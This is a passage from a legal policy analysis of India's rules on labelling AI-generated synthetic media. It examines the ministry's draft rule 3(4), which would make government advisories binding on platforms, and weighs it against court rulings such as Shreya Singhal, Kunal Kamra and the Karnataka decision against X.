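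He also argues that regulatory confusion had not deterred investors, but this is weak evidence about the advisory because his main example came six months before it. The chipmaker Nvidia announced partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata in September 2023.

The IAPP article makes the more modest claim that advisories offer insight into the government's approach. Their record as forecasts of later law is mixed. A company that started building labelling tools in March 2024 had nearly two years to prepare before the rule. *Drafting Deepfake Defences* (Obhan, 2025), a law firm's commentary, says the draft rules go a step further than the advisories and give labelling "a clear legal backbone". But a company that built an approval process into its launches would have wasted the effort, and the December demand for a reminder at every login became a duty to remind users every three months.

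The ministry's timelines were less reliable. According to Rediff's *Deepfake Crackdown* (2023), the monitoring it announced with the December advisory was to last some weeks. In January 2024 Chandrasekhar said he expected amendments to the Rules within a week, but the note at the end of the October 2025 draft lists none after April 2023.

### How the ministry made the labelling rules

The ministry published that draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (MeitY, 2025), on 22 October 2025. It opened by naming the clauses of section 87 that it relied on. It defined "synthetically generated information" as anything that a computer creates or alters so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Tools that produce such material would have had to add a label covering at least a tenth of the picture, or the first tenth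 of an audio clip.

Critics initially had two weeks to respond, but the ministry extended the deadline from 6 to 13 November (Storyboard18, 2025). The Internet Freedom Foundation had called for more time. According to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, the Foundation also said that the definition could cover satire and harmless edits, and that the mandatory label amounted to compelled speech. It pointed out that a government report earlier in 2025 had found existing law sufficient to deal with malicious synthetic media. Obhan thought the definition would cover even colour correction, and warned that users would stop noticing labels that appeared on everything.

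The ministry notified the final rules on 10 February 2026. Two publications describe what changed: *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, and *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that had commented on the draft.

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
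|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any information that appears authentic, including text | Audio and visual material only, with exceptions for routine editing, good-faith document preparation and accessibility tools |
| Label | A tenth of the picture or of the audio's length | Prominent and easy to notice, with no fixed size |
| Uploads to the largest platforms | Users declare synthetic content and platforms check | Same |
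| Prohibited synthetic content | No separate list | Platforms must use technical measures against listed kinds, including false documents and deceptive depictions of people or events |
| Takedown after a court or government order | No change to the 36-hour limit | 3 hours |
| Complaints about intimate or morphed images | No change to the 24-hour limit | 2 hours |
| Identity of an offending user | No provision | Platforms may disclose it to a complainant who claims to be a victim |

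Consultation seems to have produced the first two changes. Khaitan & Co attribute the narrower definition to feedback, and WITNESS welcomed both changes as improvements. The changes removed the parts of the draft that would have burdened ordinary users most. The startups' protest of March 2024 also won a concession, but consultation let WITNESS submit five specific recommendations on a published text before it took effect.

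The last four rows of the table support the opposite complaint. In a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation said that the final rules contained "sweeping new prohibitions absent from the draft". This is true of the list of prohibited content, which was not in the draft. The Foundation is slightly wrong to describe the 36-hour limit as part of the draft. The draft proposed no change to takedown times, which strengthens the Foundation's point that nobody had a chance to comment on a three-hour limit.

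Technology companies made the same complaint. CCIA's *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), a briefing from a trade association in Washington, objected to the additions and to the ten days that companies had to comply. It asked the government to pause the rules and reopen the consultation. One of its examples, the difficulty of detecting AI-written text, does not apply because the final rules exclude text. The government evidently did not pause the rules, since Prasada described the three-hour limit to the Lok Sabha as a current requirement in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

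The Foundation's fear that the new ban on false documents could criminalise legitimate uses of AI in preparing documents looks overstated, because the definition now exempts good-faith document preparation. Its objection to revealing users' identities is stronger. The ministry's guidance, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, says that disclosure will follow "due process and legal requirements". WITNESS notes that the rule requires neither a court order nor a warning to the user. The guidance is a page of official answers to common questions, so it cannot add those safeguards to the rule.

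The ministry therefore consulted on one version and enacted a much harsher one. Critics could at least prove this by comparing the two texts, and they could challenge in court a published rule that stated its legal basis. Users could do neither when the ministry withheld the full text of the December 2023 advisory.

The formal route also let the ministry reconsider its rules. In April 2026, two months after the labelling rules took effect, the ministry proposed changing them again to require visual labels to stay on screen for the whole length of a video. It took comments until 7 May, according to exchange4media's *IT Rules 2021 amendments* (2026). The ministry added this proposal to a package of draft amendments from 30 March, which would also make compliance with its advisories compulsory.

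## Could a new rule make the ministry's advisories binding?

MeitY could probably make some of its advisories binding through a notified rule, but only those that fill in the details of a duty the IT Rules already impose. On 30 March 2026 it published draft rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to obey its advisories to keep safe harbour. Critics say the IT Act does not permit such a rule at all. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have brought the rule into force.

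### The text of draft rule 3(4)

The draft is attached to MeitY's notice *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026). Under clause (a), an intermediary must "comply with and give effect to" clarifications, advisories, orders, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. The ministry must issue each document "by order in writing", and the document must relate to the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of requirements in Part II of the IT Rules, which contains rule 3 and the other duties of intermediaries. A court might read "by order in writing" as requiring a formal order, or might accept an ordinary letter.

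Clause (b) sets four conditions. Each document must:

- be in writing;
- clearly specify the statutory provision or legal basis for it;
- specify its scope, which intermediaries it applies to and what they must do to comply;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

Clause (c) makes compliance with advisories part of the due diligence that section 79 requires, so a platform that ignored a valid advisory would lose safe harbour under rule 7, just as it does for ignoring rule 3.

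The permission requirement of 1 March 2024 would not have met these conditions, because it had no stated legal basis and did not implement any duty in Part II.

A more modest advisory could still have a large effect. The rules of February 2026 require a prominent label on synthetic images. The ministry had proposed that the label cover a tenth of the picture, but dropped this requirement after public consultation. Under draft rule 3(4), it could write to platforms that "prominent" means a tenth of the picture, and they would have to comply. The letter would have a legal basis and a defined scope, and the ministry could plausibly claim that it was consistent with the Rules. An advisory could add even more to the duty of "reasonable efforts" in rule 3(1)(b) without contradicting it, because that phrase is vaguer.

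The ministry first set a deadline of 14 April for comments on the draft, then extended it to 7 May after adding further changes. It promised not to disclose submissions, so the public knows only those that respondents released themselves. The same package would extend the government's oversight of online news to posts by ordinary users.

### Old advisories and the "clarificatory" label

The notice describes the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural in nature", but the same sentence says one purpose is to "strengthen enforceability of Ministry directions". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the new rule would have little to strengthen if platforms already had to obey advisories. The government could answer that it only wants to remove doubt, a common reason for amending a law, but its ministers said in March 2024 that the letter of 1 March was not binding.

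SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* calls the changes substantive because platforms could now lose safe harbour over ministry documents that have so far had no legal consequences. Law firms that advise companies read the draft similarly. JSA (2026) describes the earlier advisories as "reputational pressure" that would become an express due diligence obligation, and Khaitan & Co (2026) see a potentially significant shift in how India governs platforms. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), platforms could previously contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. This is slightly overstated, because a platform that ignored an advisory might also have been neglecting a duty in the Rules.

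Labelling draft rule 3(4) a clarification could affect whether it applies to past events. Indian courts sometimes apply an amendment retrospectively if it only clarifies existing law, on the theory that the law always had that meaning, but they look at what the amendment does and are not bound by the government's label. Draft rule 3(4) would create a new duty, and the IT Act gives the government no express power to make retrospective rules. A platform should therefore not lose safe harbour for having ignored an advisory in 2024.

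It is less clear whether platforms would have to follow the advisory of 15 March 2024 once the rule took effect. Clause (a) covers "any" advisory issued by the ministry, which could include old ones. But clause (b) sets out what each document "shall" specify, which makes most sense for documents the ministry has yet to write. SFLC.in likewise warns that an advisory like the 2024 one on AI models could bind platforms if the ministry issued it after the rule took effect.

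This reading is probably right, but it would protect platforms very little, because the ministry could reissue the 2024 text. The ministry would then have to name a legal basis for each demand. That would be easy for labels, which the Rules now require, but much harder for the demand that AI models permit no bias.

### Does section 87 allow a rule like this?

The ministry relies on its general power to make rules under section 87 and on two specific clauses. One covers guidelines for intermediaries. The other covers the blocking of online content under section 69A, which has its own procedure. This second clause does little to support draft rule 3(4).

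The fullest case against the ministry's power comes from Mishra, Narain and Chowdhury (2026) in *Feedback on the Draft Information Technology*, a submission from a law and technology group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. They argue that section 87 authorises rules, but the draft would create "a secondary tier of binding instruments" that have the consequences of rules without the same scrutiny. If the government wants platforms to follow legitimate directions, they say, it should clarify the existing procedures under sections 69A and 79(3)(b). They say any wider scheme should come from Parliament, require every instrument to be published, and allow for judicial review before platforms have to comply.

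This argument rests on the general principle of administrative law that a body holding power delegated by Parliament cannot pass that power on, or exercise it through an easier procedure, unless Parliament allows it. The ministry would be using draft rule 3(4) to avoid Gazette publication and laying before Parliament for everything it issued afterwards.

The government can reasonably reply that rules cannot contain every technical detail. Indian courts allow officials to settle details as long as the rule itself sets the policy. A rule on labelling could, for example, leave the metadata format to a guideline. The new rule's validity probably depends on how broadly a court reads "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation". If those words cover only such details, the rule has a good chance of surviving. If they let the ministry add duties, the rule conflicts with section 79(2)(c),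 which requires intermediaries to follow guidelines prescribed by rules. A court seems most likely to uphold the rule on the narrow reading and strike down individual advisories that go further.

The Internet Freedom Foundation also objected, in a post on X quoted by ThePrint, that the draft would give the ministry "uncanalised power". Indian lawyers use this term for a power that the law sets no standard for exercising, which can breach the guarantee of equality in Article 14 of the Constitution. The four conditions only partly answer this objection. They regulate an advisory's form and forbid it to contradict the Act, but they do not specify when the ministry may issue one or how heavy a burden it may impose.

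SFLC.in focuses on Parliament, which could annul draft rule 3(4) but not the advisories that followed. It overstates the difference between rules and advisories when it objects that the 2024 AI advisory never received Parliament's assent, because rules do not need assent either.

### Shreya Singhal and the fact-check case

Critics also rely on *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 judgment that tied takedown duties under section 79(3)(b) to court orders and government notifications. The Supreme Court was concerned that companies such as Google and Facebook could not judge the merits of millions of private requests. It also required these orders and notifications to stay within the grounds listed in Article 19(2).

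SFLC.in points out that draft rule 3(4) mentions neither court orders nor government notifications. The draft leaves the existing takedown rule in place and adds a separate duty through the due diligence condition, so Human Rights Watch (2026), an international campaign group, isn't quite right to say that platforms would have to obey the ministry's documents "instead of" those orders and notifications.

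An advisory on label design would not conflict with *Shreya Singhal*, but one telling platforms to remove a whole category of posts very likely would. A platform could then argue that the advisory did not meet the draft's requirement of consistency with the Act. Mishra and colleagues doubt that a platform would ever make this argument. They expect a company always at risk of losing safe harbour to comply without assessing the advisory's legal merits, which is what *Shreya Singhal* was meant to prevent.

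A closer precedent is *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*, in which the Bombay High Court struck down the 2023 amendment to rule 3(1)(b)(v). The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting information about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. Kamra, a political satirist, challenged it along with groups representing journalists and publishers. Two judges reached opposite conclusions in January 2024, and a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, decided against the government that September.

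Chandurkar held that the amendment exceeded the IT Act and breached the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and freedom to carry on a business. He found that the words "fake", "false" and "misleading" were too vague, that the threat to safe harbour would chill speech, and that the amendment let the government judge claims about itself. The government's appeal was still pending before the Supreme Court when SFLC.in commented on the 2026 draft.

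Draft rule 3(4), like the fact-check amendment, makes safe harbour depend on a decision by the executive. The fact-check case therefore helps the critics, especially on whether the IT Act permits this. Its free speech reasoning is harder to apply, because the amendment singled out statements about the government, while the draft rule does not target any particular speech. That reasoning would probably work better against an individual advisory than against the rule itself.

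### What the government can say for the draft

The government's supporters can point to the consistency condition. JSA notes that an overreaching direction could be vulnerable to challenge under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts issue orders against the government. Even foreign companies could use such a challenge, because although they cannot rely on Article 19, they can argue that the ministry has exceeded its powers under the Act.

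Challenging an advisory in court would give a platform limited protection. Unless the court suspended the advisory, the platform would have to comply during the case or risk losing its immunity. Mishra and colleagues also note that the draft does not require the ministry to publish its advisories, so users would be no better able to challenge them than they are now.

The ministry also says the amendments would improve legal certainty, and to some extent they would. The draft's best feature is that it would require each advisory to specify whom it covers, so startups would not have to learn this from a minister's post on X. But the ministry could already specify this in every advisory without making any of them binding.

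The added certainty would also mean more work for companies. JSA expects them to need a formal process for receiving the ministry's communications, legal review of each direction and a record of how they carried it out. Large social networks already employ people to do this, but small hosting companies may not.

### The Karnataka ruling against X

The most helpful court decision for the government is the Karnataka High Court's September 2025 ruling against X Corp, which owns the social network X. The case concerned Sahyog, an online portal through which government agencies and police send platforms takedown notices under section 79(3)(b). The company argued that this provision only describes when a platform loses immunity and gives officials no power to order removals, so the government had to use section 69A, which has more safeguards.

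Justice M. Nagaprasanna, sitting as a single judge, dismissed X's petition and upheld the portal. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke Article 19. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* dealt with the 2011 rules and did not control the interpretation of the 2021 Rules. If other courts accept the second holding, critics of draft rule 3(4) will be much less able to rely on *Shreya Singhal*. The ruling also supports the broader idea that the executive can make platforms act by threatening their safe harbour, without going to court first.

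But the ruling does not settle whether section 87 permits draft rule 3(4). Sahyog notices are based on section 79(3)(b), which mentions notification by the government, whereas the Act contains no similar reference to advisories.

The takedown rule, rule 3(1)(d), also has safeguards that draft rule 3(4) lacks. The ministry amended it with effect from 15 November 2025 to make removals, in its words, "transparent, proportionate and accountable". It now sets a minimum rank for the officials who can send notices and provides for monthly review by a senior official. Even with these changes, Singh (2026) reported in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that officials were using section 79(3)(b) to force takedowns with little transparency or legal recourse.

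X appealed. The Supreme Court has since halted four cases in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, and these probably include X's appeal. The government wants the Supreme Court to take over the cases and decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned Kamra's separate petition against the portal in September. The Karnataka ruling therefore still stands, but it is an uncertain basis for a new rule.

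### Where the proposal stood in December 2026

In August 2026 an official said the ministry might notify draft rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). There has been no clear sign since that it did so, and the ministry has continued to issue advisories as before.

One of them, dated 8 October, asked large platforms to prioritise action against unlawful content about ongoing protests when authorised government bodies complained. Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, says it also asked for labels on synthetic content, especially content presented as showing current events. Platforms were to cooperate with law enforcement within the IT Rules' time limits, but the article cites no specific rule as the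 basis for the advisory. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) adds that the ministry wanted user awareness campaigns and told platforms that their actions must comply with the IT Act and Rules.

Under draft rule 3(4), the ministry could make the labels binding by tying them to the February 2026 rules, but it would have difficulty finding an existing duty to run awareness campaigns. The ministry also expressed concern in the advisory about posts "presented out of context". That phrase could describe a lot of lawful political speech, so a binding version would be much more troubling than a request.

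The advisory on sharing takedown notices with users, reported on 2 December, shows why some users might welcome a binding rule. According to Hindustan Times, platforms were to outline the action taken and the alleged violation, but the advisory did not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

The ministry may have been responding to a Punjab and Haryana High Court decision from earlier in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that the IT Rules do not expressly require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, but the court held that natural justice, meaning basic fairness in official decisions, requires it. According to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*, the court read this duty into the Rules and placed it on the authorities that order the takedown. The advisory instead asks platforms to tell users, and for now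 a platform can probably decline without losing safe harbour. Under draft rule 3(4), the ministry could argue that the advisory implements a duty the court has already found in the Rules.

In November 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government was considering withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote users' posts, leaving it only for services that carry messages between users without interfering with them. The discussions were preliminary, and the change would require Parliament to amend the IT Act. If Parliament did so, the largest social networks would have much less immunity to lose by ignoring an advisory, so draft rule 3(4) would have less force against them.
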